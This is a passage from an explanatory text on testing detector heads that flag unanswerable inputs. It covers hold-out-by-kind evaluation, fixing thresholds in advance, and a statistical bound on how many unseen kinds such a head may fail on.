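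1. **Sort the flagged examples by kind.** Closely related kinds belong together. If 84 ÷ 0 is in the test, 23 mod 0 should not be in training, because a head that looks for a final zero would catch both.
2. **Hold out one kind at a time.** Train a new head on the other kinds, and use only those kinds to choose its settings and decide when to stop training.
3. **Add ordinary inputs that look like flagged ones.** For the calculator, these include 0 ÷ 5, 6 + 0, 84 ÷ 10 and √9. For framed outliers, they would be ordinary photographs with the same frame. Put some in training and keep others for the test.
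4. **Fix the threshold before the test.** For example, set it to accept 95% of a separate sample of ordinary inputs. Don't adjust it after seeing results on the held-out kind.
5. **Report each kind separately.** Give the share caught for every held-out kind, with the worst result next to the mean, and the share of false alarms on the lookalike inputs.

Also testing each head on new examples of the kinds it was trained on gives the generalisation gap. The fourth step matters because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Some of Lavi and colleagues' detectors ranked questions from a new dataset fairly well but flagged most of the answerable ones as unanswerable at their original threshold.

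The mean catch rate across held-out kinds can hide a serious failure on one of them. Suppose a head catches 92%, 88%, 81% and 35% of the examples in four held-out kinds. The mean is 74%, which might be acceptable for some uses, but someone who often types square roots of negative numbers needs to know whether the head catches only 35% of those.

When a detector does badly on one kind of unanswerable input and developers add examples of it to training, that kind is no longer unseen. They can't use a good score on it to predict what the retrained head will miss, so they need other unseen kinds for a new test.

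### What ten successes prove

Suppose developers set aside ten randomly chosen kinds of unanswerable input and train a detector head on other kinds. The head passes a kind if it catches at least 90% of the examples of that kind. If it would fail on a share f of all kinds, the probability that it passes all ten is (1 − f)¹⁰.

For f = 0.1 that probability is 35%, so a head that fails on one kind in ten could easily pass. At f = 0.26 it drops to about 5%. The 95% upper limit on f is therefore

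1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

If the head succeeds on all ten kinds of unanswerable input tested, it could still fail on up to 26% of kinds, at 95% confidence. If it fails on one of the ten, the limit is 39%. The table shows how the limit falls as more kinds are tested.

| Kinds tested, all passed | Upper limit on the share of kinds it fails on |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
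| 299 | 1% |

Testing thousands more examples of the same ten kinds doesn't lower the limit. If the head catches all of 100 random divisions by zero, it probably misses less than 3% of that kind. If it catches all of 10,000, the figure falls to 0.03%. The extra examples are stronger evidence that the head catches division by zero, but they add no information about an eleventh kind. Treating 100,000 examples from ten kinds as independent evidence about all invalid inputs would give a limit of 0.003%, thousands of times lower than the 26% that ten kinds support.

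Splitting the kinds more finely doesn't help either, because the calculation treats each kind as a separate random draw. Developers could split division by zero into ten kinds by the first digit of the number being divided, but these would be near copies, and a head that catches one would almost certainly catch the rest.

The 26% limit also applies to a single head tested on kinds that played no part in its training. If developers instead hold out each kind in turn, they train a different head each time, and the heads share most of their training data. Ten good results then suggest that the training method works, but the limit is only a rough guide to how the final head will do.

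The assumption of random draws is the hardest to meet. Developers usually test the kinds of unanswerable input they thought of or could find data for, and those may be easier to detect than the kinds nobody anticipated. If so, the true failure rate could be well above 26%, and it would be impossible to tell from the test results.

Developers of a system already in use can do better by sampling its real inputs, having people pick out the invalid ones, and testing the head on the kinds they belong to. Common kinds come up more often in the sample, so f becomes the share of invalid inputs that belong to kinds the head fails on, which is usually more useful. But the sample has to include invalid inputs that the current detector accepted, because people who check only flagged inputs won't find the kinds it misses.
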